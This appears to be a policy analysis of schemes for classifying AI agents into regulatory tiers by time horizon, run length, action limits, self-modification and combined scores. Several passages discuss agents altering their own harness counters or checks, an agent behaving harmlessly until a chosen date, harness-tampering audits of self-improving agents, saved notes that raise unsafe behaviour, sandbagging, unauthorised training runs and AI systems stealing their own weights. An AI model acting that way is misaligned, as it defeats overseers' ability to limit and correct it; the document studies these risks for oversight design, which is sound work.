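The time horizon doesn't distinguish the two agents, because both could run on the same model, and neither job needs a long horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. Likewise, reading a sensor 600 times is a task of a few seconds done 600 times.

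For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude rated nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine monitoring of computer systems averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and 2.2. The more autonomous activity was rated less risky, though the scores are rough and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

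Clock time also depends on how fast the model runs. Anthropic offered a mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster. In that mode, an agent that spent all its time generating output would finish a 100-minute job in 40 minutes, and so fall under a one-hour limit that it exceeds at normal speed. It would take the same actions, but anyone watching would have less time to stop it.

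### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task.
2. METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task. Software scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated.
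3. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the horizon, the curve can be written as

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success declines. Take an invented model with *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1. Its chance of success is 80% on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of only one.

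A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR says the horizon is not the time an agent can work by itself. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model with a 27-hour horizon might need only an afternoon for a task that takes a person 27 hours.

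Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A tier with a fixed limit on the horizon would need frequent revision.

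### How far to trust the 27 hours

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as times vary between individuals. A model with an estimated horizon of 27 hours could then have a true horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, so a regulator with a 24-hour threshold couldn't be sure whether the model was above or below it.

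Long tasks are the hardest to calibrate, because someone has to pay experts to spend days on them. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that took eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others (METR, 2026). In a later note, METR (2026) reported that the whole suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the uncertainty from the choice of tasks was often a factor of two in either direction. METR went on to warn that the suite was unreliable above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks.

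Multiplying the human time for a task by the same factor doesn't always increase its difficulty for AI by the same amount either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Tiers set at these three lengths would be unevenly spaced in difficulty.

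The biggest doubt is about work that software can't score. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six current models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI needed done, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

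Naam (2026) estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, METR-style horizons are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from a different index of capability rather than from METR's measurements. The direction seems right, though, since METR also finds that agents do worse on messier tasks.

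A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold for a safety rule. A hacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable agent, while a hospital needs one that almost never fails. METR says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks.

Even with a perfect measure of a model's time horizon, a regulator would know only how the model performs in a particular harness, not what job someone has given it. The sensor agent would be in the same tier as an agent that uses the same model to break into computers. A long horizon is a good reason to test a model for dangerous abilities, but time horizon is a poor way to rank the agents that companies build with the model.

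### How long agents work in practice

Anthropic can measure clock time directly in Claude Code because it supplies both the harness and the model. It timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled and people came back from their holidays.

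The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed, and that existing models could have worked alone for longer than users let them. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic notes that these figures aren't directly comparable, because the time horizon measures how long a task would take a person and the turn length measures how long the agent ran. The data end before Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, so current runs may well be longer.

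These figures make it hard to say which tier Claude Code belongs in. Nearly all of its turns would fit within the one-hour limit of tier 2. But the scheme classifies an agent by its longest run, so one user who let it run unattended for 90 minutes would move it to tier 3. An autonomy certificate for a configurable product has the same problem.

Run length also depends on how readily an agent asks for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and each question ended a turn. A limit on run length would therefore favour agents that stop when they are unsure, which is desirable, but it would equally favour agents that stop to ask pointless questions.

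Anthropic couldn't produce the same statistics for agents that other companies build on its models, because it receives their requests one at a time and has no reliable way to link them into sessions. A legal limit on unattended work would have to apply to whoever runs the harness, since the model's supplier may not know how long an agent has been running.

### Osogami's limit on consecutive actions

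The most developed proposal for regulating unattended work measures it in actions instead of hours. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025), a researcher at IBM, addresses the risk of human extinction and other irreversible global catastrophes. The paper argues that training compute misses agents whose abilities come mostly from the computation they do while working. That computation is hard to count, because several copies of an agent can share a problem and any of them can store results for later. It is also impossible to monitor the whole state of the world for signs of approaching catastrophe. Actions are easier to observe, because developers specify them in advance and the agent can record each one it takes.

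Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. Once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, whatever the starting conditions, sequences of *T* actions count as acceptable, and agents may take *T* actions in a row. For example, if the evidence covers sequences of nine actions, an agent may take ten before it has to involve a human.

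The argument assumes that the *T* − 1 actions leave the world in a very safe state and that no single further action can cause a catastrophe from there. Osogami would therefore deny agents any action that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

An appendix gives a mathematical version. Let *g*(*z*) be the unknown danger of a sequence *z*, where 0 or less is acceptable. Osogami assumes that the values of *g* for two sequences can't differ by more than the distance between them, which in the simplest case is the difference in their lengths. If every sequence of nine actions scores −1 or less, every sequence of ten scores 0 or less and is acceptable. A sequence of eleven might score 1, so the limit has to stay at ten until experience shows that sequences of ten also score −1 or less.

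Taken literally, this assumption is far too strong. It implies that any two sequences of ten actions are equally dangerous, because they have the same length and the distance between them is therefore zero. But ten sensor readings and ten trades don't carry the same risk. Osogami mentions finer measures of similarity, which would avoid this problem, but under them each sequence that has proved safe would be evidence for the safety of far fewer others. Osogami presents the mathematics as a guide to design and says that real evidence has to support the assumptions.

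Under one version of the rule, a developer or deployer would submit three things to a regulator:

- the action space, which describes every action the agent may take autonomously
- the autonomy limit, which is the longest permitted sequence, with an explanation of how the developer counts it
- safety evidence from shorter sequences, such as test results and records of past use.

The regulator would decide whether to allow deployment, with different limits for different types of agent. The agent would track its own actions and shut down when it reached the limit. Developers and deployers who broke the rule would face penalties.

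### Ten trillion sequences

Suppose a company applies to deploy an office agent that can take 20 different actions, with a limit of ten actions per run. There are 20^10 possible sequences of ten actions, or about 10 trillion. The rule requires evidence about sequences of nine, of which there are 512 billion. If the company has records of a million runs, all different, it has tried about one sequence in 512,000. The true share is smaller, because this count treats "pay an invoice" as one action whatever the amount and whoever receives it.

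Osogami requires "sufficient empirical evidence", not a test of every sequence. That may be reasonable for agents that mostly repeat familiar routines, since the sequences they use could be a tiny and well-tested fraction of the total. It is less reassuring for an agent that searches for better ways to reach its goal, because it may find a sequence that no earlier agent tried. Osogami fears optimised sequences like that most.

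A clean record is also limited evidence about rare events. Even if the million runs were a fair sample of future ones, having no catastrophes among them would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about three in a million. That limit is far from "very low" for a catastrophe that could end civilisation.

The sample may not be fair either. Osogami notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, such as 1 January 2026, by which time people would already be using it. Because the evidence covers only one sequence in 512,000, it mainly shows what the agent has chosen to do so far, and the agent can choose differently later. Its intentions wouldn't matter if the evidence covered every sequence, because nothing it could do within the limit would be dangerous. The limit would still restrict how much the agent could do before meeting a human, but the regulator might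 by then have raised it several times because of the agent's good behaviour.

Starting conditions cause a similar problem. Ten actions that are harmless in an empty test database could destroy records in a live one. Osogami replies that the influence of the starting point may fade over a long sequence, as it does in some mathematical models, but concedes that the conditions for this rarely hold in the real world.

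Osogami accepts that the rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intended. If each additional action required a month of experience, raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 would take more than 82 years, and Codex can already make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Osogami doesn't specify the waiting period, and a regulator could start from a higher number or use larger steps, but larger steps would weaken the argument that the next sequence is only slightly different from the ones already tried.

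### What counts as one action

The developer defines both the actions and how they are counted. A thousand trades would take a thousand steps if a trading company listed "place an order" as an action, but could take only one if it listed "submit a batch of orders". A command line distorts this count just as it distorts a count of tools.

Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software or interactions with people, and leaving out individual tokens and internal reasoning. A regulator could go further and count only actions that change something. The sensor agent would then have a count of zero and the trading agent 1,000, which is a much better comparison than clock time or a plain action count. Counting only irreversible actions would be narrower still, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible.

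Osogami has two replies to the worry that developers will choose convenient definitions of actions. First, developers want useful agents, so they have an incentive to define actions that let the agent do its job, and doing so makes them list everything it may do. Second, an agent isn't ready for deployment if its action space is so open-ended that nobody can establish the safety of each action.

A limit on the number of actions seems to encourage developers to put more into each action, since that is the easiest way to make an agent more useful under the limit. The rule about open-ended action spaces would block that, but an agent with an unrestricted command line or web browser could hardly pass it, and general-purpose tools of that kind made up almost half of downloads in Stein's survey. A regulator would have to ban many of the most popular agents or accept a definition of "action" that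 conceals most of what they do.

Osogami also leaves open how to make agents stop at the limit. The paper suggests building the limit into the agent's goals, so that the agent either finishes in time or shuts itself down. A counter in the harness would be safer because it wouldn't rely on the model to stop itself, but it would work only if the model couldn't alter the harness.

Limiting the number of actions between checks can be worthwhile even without proof that every shorter sequence is safe. If the trading agent can lose at most $500 per trade, a thousand trades could cost its owner $500,000, while a limit of 50 trades between checks would keep the loss before each check to at most $25,000. This works because the harm from each action has a known maximum, which is true of capped payments but not of commands on a server.

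### Several agents acting together

A limit for each agent achieves little if ten agents share the work, because each could make 50 trades and stop, and together they could lose $250,000. Osogami therefore extends the rule to groups of agents. When one agent passes its results to another and both carry on, their actions form a branching tree, or in complex cases a graph, that shows which actions led to which. A graph of *N* actions is acceptable if all graphs of *N* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable.

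With the extension, the evidence covers an even smaller share of the possible cases. If each action after the first can follow from any earlier one, the 10 trillion sequences of ten actions become about 3.7 quintillion trees.

Counting the actions is manageable when one controller directs all the agents, because the controller can keep a running total. Without a controller, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that reinforce each other by chance. For example, the trading agents of two unconnected companies might react to each other's sales, and prices could collapse while each company's count stayed within its limit.

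## Self-modification and access to code and parameters

A counter that stops a trading agent after 50 trades is useless if the agent can edit the counter. The same is true of permission rules, approval prompts and logs, which are mostly part of the harness. If an agent can change its own harness, a regulator has less reason to trust any other measurement of the agent.

For a regulator, asking what an agent can change is more useful than asking whether it can modify itself. An expenses agent that saves the hotel cap for next month can modify itself, and so can an agent that retrains its own model. Some companies advertise the ability. NVIDIA's *Autonomous AI Agents* describes "self-evolving" agents that keep improving their own prompts, tools, memory and workflows.

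### Six kinds of change

| What the agent changes | Access it needs | Does the change last? | How to detect it | Do earlier safety tests still apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Saved notes | A memory store it can write to | Until someone deletes the notes | Read the notes | Only to an agent with the same notes |
| 2. Standing instructions and skill files | The files that the harness loads into the prompt | In every session that loads them | Compare versions of the files | Only to the tested version |
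| 3. Tools written during work | Ability to write and run code, and a place to keep it | If the agent saves the tool | Look for new programs and log their use | Not to actions that the new tool makes possible |
| 4. Harness code | The folder that contains the harness | In every later run | Compare the code with an approved copy | To the model alone, but not to the agent |
| 5. The model's parameters | Training software, computing power and a way to put the new version into use | Until someone restores the old version | Compare checksums | No |
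| 6. The training of a successor | Influence over another model's data, code or training run | In the new model | Monitor computing use and training records | No, because the successor is a different model |

A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, such as preparing an invoice. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. It can show that a model's parameters have changed, but not what the change does. A note is much easier to read than parameters, but its effect on the agent may still be unexpected.

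An agent can have a higher level of access without having all the lower ones. For example, it might have access to training software but no lasting memory. One change can also involve several levels. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a "self-edit" as a procedure that could update a model's parameters, alter how the model behaves while running, or improve the software around it.

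Tools count toward an agent's self-modification tier only if the agent keeps them. Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rewrites its own tools while fixing software. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) discusses agents that store tools they wrote or found online and reuse them on tasks that look similar. For example, a script that empties a test folder could delete customers' files if the agent later ran it on a live server.

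### Notes that make an agent less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that saved notes can make an agent less safe even if they all come from harmless tasks. The illustrative four-tier scheme allows these seemingly harmless notes in tier 2.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each agent first did ordinary tasks on the web and saved short lessons about how to complete them. They then gave each agent harmful tasks, and the harness added the three most relevant lessons to the prompt. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

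On BrowserART, a set of harmful tasks for agents that use a web browser, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% without the lessons to 50% with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 17% to 23%. All seven models behaved unsafely more often on all three of the study's benchmarks, though some increases were only about two percentage points.

To rule out an effect of prompt length, the researchers also replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. In this experiment, where the agents kept adding lessons as they worked, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with the lessons and 38% with the extra instructions. Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the lessons.

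This probably happened because the lessons described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Adding lessons from tasks the agent had refused reduced the unsafe behaviour, but the agent then refused more harmless requests.

The decline can also be sudden. In a service scenario in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), an agent's safety was stable until it collapsed at round 60, so an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be more resistant. Still, a test of an agent with an empty memory is weak evidence of how the same agent will behave after months of use. Testers could repeat the test with memory copied from a long-running agent.

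### Agents that rewrite their own harness

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system in which programming agents rewrite their own code. It started with one simple agent that had two tools, a command line and a file editor. The model inside it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was frozen, meaning that its parameters couldn't change. The system then went through 80 rounds of the following cycle:

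1. It chooses an agent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests agents on problems in existing software, rose from 20% to 50%. Its score on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One improvement let the agent edit part of a file instead of replacing all of it. Another had it attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best solution.

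These improvements also worked with a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the rewritten one. In a comparison where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon slowed, which suggests that the agents had also become better at modifying themselves.

Later systems have scored higher. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that one of them, Group-Evolving Agents, scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified, though a stronger underlying model could explain part of the gain.

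The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change their self-improvement cycle. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) relaxed this restriction by letting agents rewrite the procedure that proposes and makes improvements. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, the median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from fixing the format.

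The ability to improve agents also carried over to new work. Agents developed on paper review and robotics could produce better agents for grading mathematics, while the starting agent made almost no progress on this in 50 attempts. The researchers caution that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement. The model and the tests were fixed, and the main experiments also fixed the method of choosing which agents to modify.

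The Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents* experiments both used sandboxes, and the Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no evidence of harmful behaviour. A later automated audit, which can itself make mistakes, flagged possible integrity faults in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and 74% of those in *Hyperagents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026, *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*).

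### A model that changes its own parameters

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own training material. Their system, SEAL, learns facts from a short passage as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes statements that follow from it.
2. A separate program trains the model on this material, which changes its parameters.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
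4. If its answers have improved, the system trains the model to write more material like that.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training. Training it on the passage alone raised its score only to 33.5%. Adding statements the model had written raised the score to 39.7%, or to 47.0% once the model had practised writing them. That was slightly better than the 46.3% it reached with statements from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

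As the updates accumulated, the model got worse at answering questions about earlier passages. The experiment measured factual recall, not safety, but an update that damages one learned behaviour could damage others, including the refusal of harmful requests. Developers therefore can't assume that safety tests of the old parameters apply to the new ones.

Testing every new version would be difficult. SEAL took 30 to 45 seconds to make and evaluate one update, which would allow roughly 1,900 to 2,900 updates a day. A regulator could instead require the developer to keep the old version in service while the changes accumulate, and to test the combined result before switching to it.

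The illustrative scheme would put an agent built on SEAL in tier 4 because it can change its parameters, even if it only learns facts from short passages. An agent that saves notes could be in tier 2 even if the notes make it more willing to carry out harmful tasks. An agent's tier shows which parts of it may have changed since the last test, but not how dangerous the changes are.

### Agents that are hard to classify

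A programming agent that can edit every file in a customer's project but none of its own doesn't belong on the harness rung as long as that restriction holds. The first agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine also had only a command line and a file editor, so the main difference is whether the agent can access its own folder. A regulator should check that software blocks this access. The agent is on rung 2 if it can edit the standing instructions it loads in each session, which may be stored in the customer's project.

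Another agent has no direct access to its parameters but can order a fine-tuning job, in which a training service adjusts a model using examples the customer supplies. A rule about direct access would not cover this agent or SEAL, where the model only writes the training material and another program makes the update. A better rule would be based on what the agent can cause to happen. If it can order the job and then switch itself to the new model, it can change its own parameters. If a person decides whether to use the new model, the agent is closer to rung 6, and the regulator should look at how that person decides.

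Lasting memory can change an agent's behaviour without changing its code or parameters. A definition of self-modification that excluded memory would miss the decline that Zhao and colleagues found, but one that included it would cover any assistant that remembers its user's preferences. A narrower rule could require review of remembered methods but not of remembered facts, such as the hotel cap. Some notes would be hard to classify because they could act as both. For example, "The manager always approves hotel charges" is a statement of fact, but it could also teach the agent to stop asking for approval.

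Autonomy scales can give low scores to agents that modify themselves. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) reserves its highest level for systems that revise their own goals and operating parameters. Hermes, an agent with a nightly self-improvement cycle, scores only 1.86 out of 5 for its behaviour when idle, because the cycle follows a schedule. The exact score is uncertain, since Presgraves was the only rater and relied mostly on product documentation, but an agent can clearly change itself every night without choosing when to do so.

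### When a self-change is a substantial modification in EU law

The EU's AI Act allows for systems that change after release by mentioning "adaptiveness after deployment" in its definition of an AI system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* interprets this phrase as including the accumulation of memory. But a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements.

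Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them. The definition doesn't specify who or what makes the change, so an agent's change to itself could qualify.

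For example, a high-risk recruitment agent might change in three ways:

- It saves each employer's preferred interview times, as its documentation says it will. This is probably not a substantial modification.
- It saves a lesson that candidates with career breaks rarely get hired, and starts to give them lower scores. If the provider did not plan for this, it could well be a substantial modification, because it may affect the agent's accuracy and its treatment of applicants.
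- It writes a tool that monitors existing employees and recommends dismissals. This changes the agent's purpose, so it probably qualifies if the provider assessed the agent only for recruitment.

The second change needs only a saved note, while a planned monthly update to the parameters might not qualify. Whether a change qualifies depends more on the provider's documentation and the change's effect than on the tier. It is less clear how detailed the documentation has to be. If a provider wrote that the agent "may improve its own tools", a regulator could reasonably object that this doesn't determine any particular change in advance.

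*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the AI Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Providers of high-risk agents would therefore need to record changes to notes, instructions and tools as well as code. Most programming agents are probably not high-risk, so they could rewrite their entire harness without a new conformity assessment.

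### Thresholds for automated AI research

An agent with no access to its own code or parameters may still help train the model that replaces it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a small part of this work. An agent has to improve a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions well. The agent can search for data, write code and choose the training method. According to *AutoTrainess* (2026), the benchmark uses four small base models and seven target tests.

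In results from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions. Agents outperformed the official versions on some narrow goals. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while the official version scored 67%. OpenAI has released much stronger models since then, so the gap between the averages may now be smaller.

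In 2024, an international group of scientists called for a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. They did not specify what would count as meaningful approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-day workshop where 20 experts tried to make the red line more precise. The experts agreed on two thresholds, each with two recommendations that developers should carry out before reaching it.

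A company crosses the first threshold when agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up the agents would reduce its productivity in software research and development more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Before then, the company should:

- thoroughly understand how it trains its systems, tests them and establishes that they are safe, even if agents do much of the work
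- be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.

The second threshold is for agents that can quickly improve themselves or other systems to the point of catastrophic capability. "Quickly" means within about a year, and "catastrophic" means enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need help from no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They would also need less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, which is still a great deal. Before this point, developers should:

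- rapidly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research
- have security strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the AI systems themselves from stealing critical software, including model parameters.

Clymer and colleagues describe the thresholds, which are not binding, as "communication tools, not triggers for action". The first threshold would be hard to enforce anyway, because no company will lay off half of its researchers to make the comparison. The paper suggests watching indirect signs, such as how much code agents write, how useful staff say they are, and whether they can do tasks that take people weeks.

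The paper also projected that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, time horizons would reach 40 hours about two months later. The projection therefore looks about right, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company reaches it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress reaches double its previous rate, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

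This threshold is high, because agents could do nearly all of the company's research without meeting the first condition, as long as a few researchers remained irreplaceable. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a lower threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. The company now says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements. At the current threshold, it plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work, use AI to search them for problems, and publish risk reports with outside review. It also recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own.

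OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has thresholds for self-improvement. It was still in use in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the framework for using the term "superhuman research-scientist" without a clear criterion. It also points out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but none for self-improvement. Self-improvement would be harder for outsiders to evaluate than most dangerous abilities. To judge whether automation had doubled the rate of progress, for example, they would need the company's records of staffing, computing power and research results as well as access to the model.

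## Combining several features into one tier

A regulator who grades an agent on several features still has to turn the grades into one tier. Suppose an agent is in tier 4 of the illustrative four-tier scheme for its context window and in tier 1 for everything else. Its overall tier depends on the rule:

- The highest-feature rule puts it in tier 4, because its highest grade decides. The illustrative scheme works this way.
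- Averaging gives (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1.75, which a regulator would probably round to tier 2.
- A weighted score makes some features count for more. If context counted for half and the other three features for a sixth each, the agent would score 2.5.
- An all-conditions rule puts an agent in a high tier only if it meets the conditions for that tier on every feature, so this agent stays in tier 1.

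Given the same feature grades, the highest-feature rule produces the fewest misses and the most false alarms. The all-conditions rule does the reverse, and averages fall in between.

### One high grade is enough

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a highest-feature rule for deciding who may use an AI system. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone may use them, even anonymously. Tier 2 systems are for research and development, and their users face more identity checks and monitoring as the systems become more capable. Tier 3 covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use them, and developers may not publish their weights.

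The model grades each system from 1 to 3 on four axes:

- capability, estimated from training compute, benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities
- autonomy, on a five-level scale that runs from answering prompts to acquiring resources or creating sub-agents
- the consequences of errors or misuse in the system's field, such as finance or defence
- the developer's declared purpose and its evidence of safety.

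The system's tier is the highest of the four grades, so a developer can't use a harmless purpose to offset a dangerous ability. A system offered for education goes into tier 3 if its autonomy grade is 3.

The drawback is that one badly defined axis can decide the tier by itself. Toh and Jain put any system offered "for autonomous operation" in tier 3. Taken literally, this rule would give only vetted organisations access to an agent that runs unattended with only a calculator. Their autonomy axis is more carefully defined, because its upper levels involve power over things outside the agent as well as independence.

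The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, data sensitivity, system reach and reversibility. It then applies these rules:

- The agent is high-risk if any dimension scores 3, or if its user can only observe it (level 5 on the autonomy scale).
- It is medium-risk if its highest score is 2, or if its average is at least 1.5.
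- It is low-risk if every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.

The average score never changes an agent's tier, although the framework's designers say it helps to separate medium from low risk. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low tier. Apart from the check on autonomy level, any 3 makes an agent high-risk, a 2 with no 3s makes it medium-risk, and only an agent with twelve 1s is low-risk.

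Few agents will score 1 on all twelve dimensions. The designers scored a typical example of each of seven kinds of agent and found four high-risk, three medium-risk and none low-risk. Even an autocomplete tool that only suggests code was medium-risk, because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code.

If each of twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, a 20% chance of scoring 2 and a 70% chance of scoring 1, then 72% of agents (1 − 0.9^12) would have at least one 3. Only 1.4% (0.7^12) would be low-risk. Real scores are probably correlated, since an agent that can reach many systems can usually harm many people, and correlation would make the high tier smaller. But adding a dimension can raise an agent's tier but never lower it. With four dimensions instead of twelve, the same 10% chance would put 34% of agents in the high tier.

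The designers anticipate the objection that this is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that finding the serious property early gives developers time to build safeguards. This is a good reason to report the property, but a weaker one to require third-party validation, continuous monitoring and regulatory reporting for most agents, because a tier that contains most agents doesn't help a regulator decide where to look first.

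A highest-feature rule is also sensitive to mistakes in a single score. ARC's example transaction agent can make purchases and payments, yet it scores 1 for "action authority", a score the framework's definitions reserve for read-only or advisory agents. Full authority to execute transactions scores 3. Correcting this score would move the agent from medium to high risk but raise its average only from 1.25 to 1.42.

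### Three agents in the illustrative scheme

Three invented agents show how the rules work when the features are poor measures of risk. A contract reader has a huge context window, but it can only open documents, and a lawyer approves each step. A travel assistant can search 60 airline and hotel sites but can't book anything, and its user approves every search. An operations agent maintains a company's servers through an administrator's command line, which can do the work of hundreds of narrower tools. It works for up to 50 minutes between checks. It runs on a separate computer that the command line can't reach, so it can't modify itself.

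| | Contract reader | Operations agent | Travel assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | 2 million tokens: tier 4 | 32,000 tokens: tier 1 | 100,000 tokens: tier 2 |
| Tools | 1, read-only: tier 1 | 1 command line: tier 1 | 60, read-only: tier 4 |
| Longest unattended run | None: tier 1 | 50 minutes: tier 2 | None: tier 1 |
| Self-modification | None: tier 1 | None: tier 1 | None: tier 1 |
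| **Highest feature** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | 1.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| **All conditions** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The operations agent can do by far the most damage, since it could delete the company's databases before anyone looked. The highest-feature rule and the average both rank it last, and the all-conditions rule puts all three agents in the same tier.

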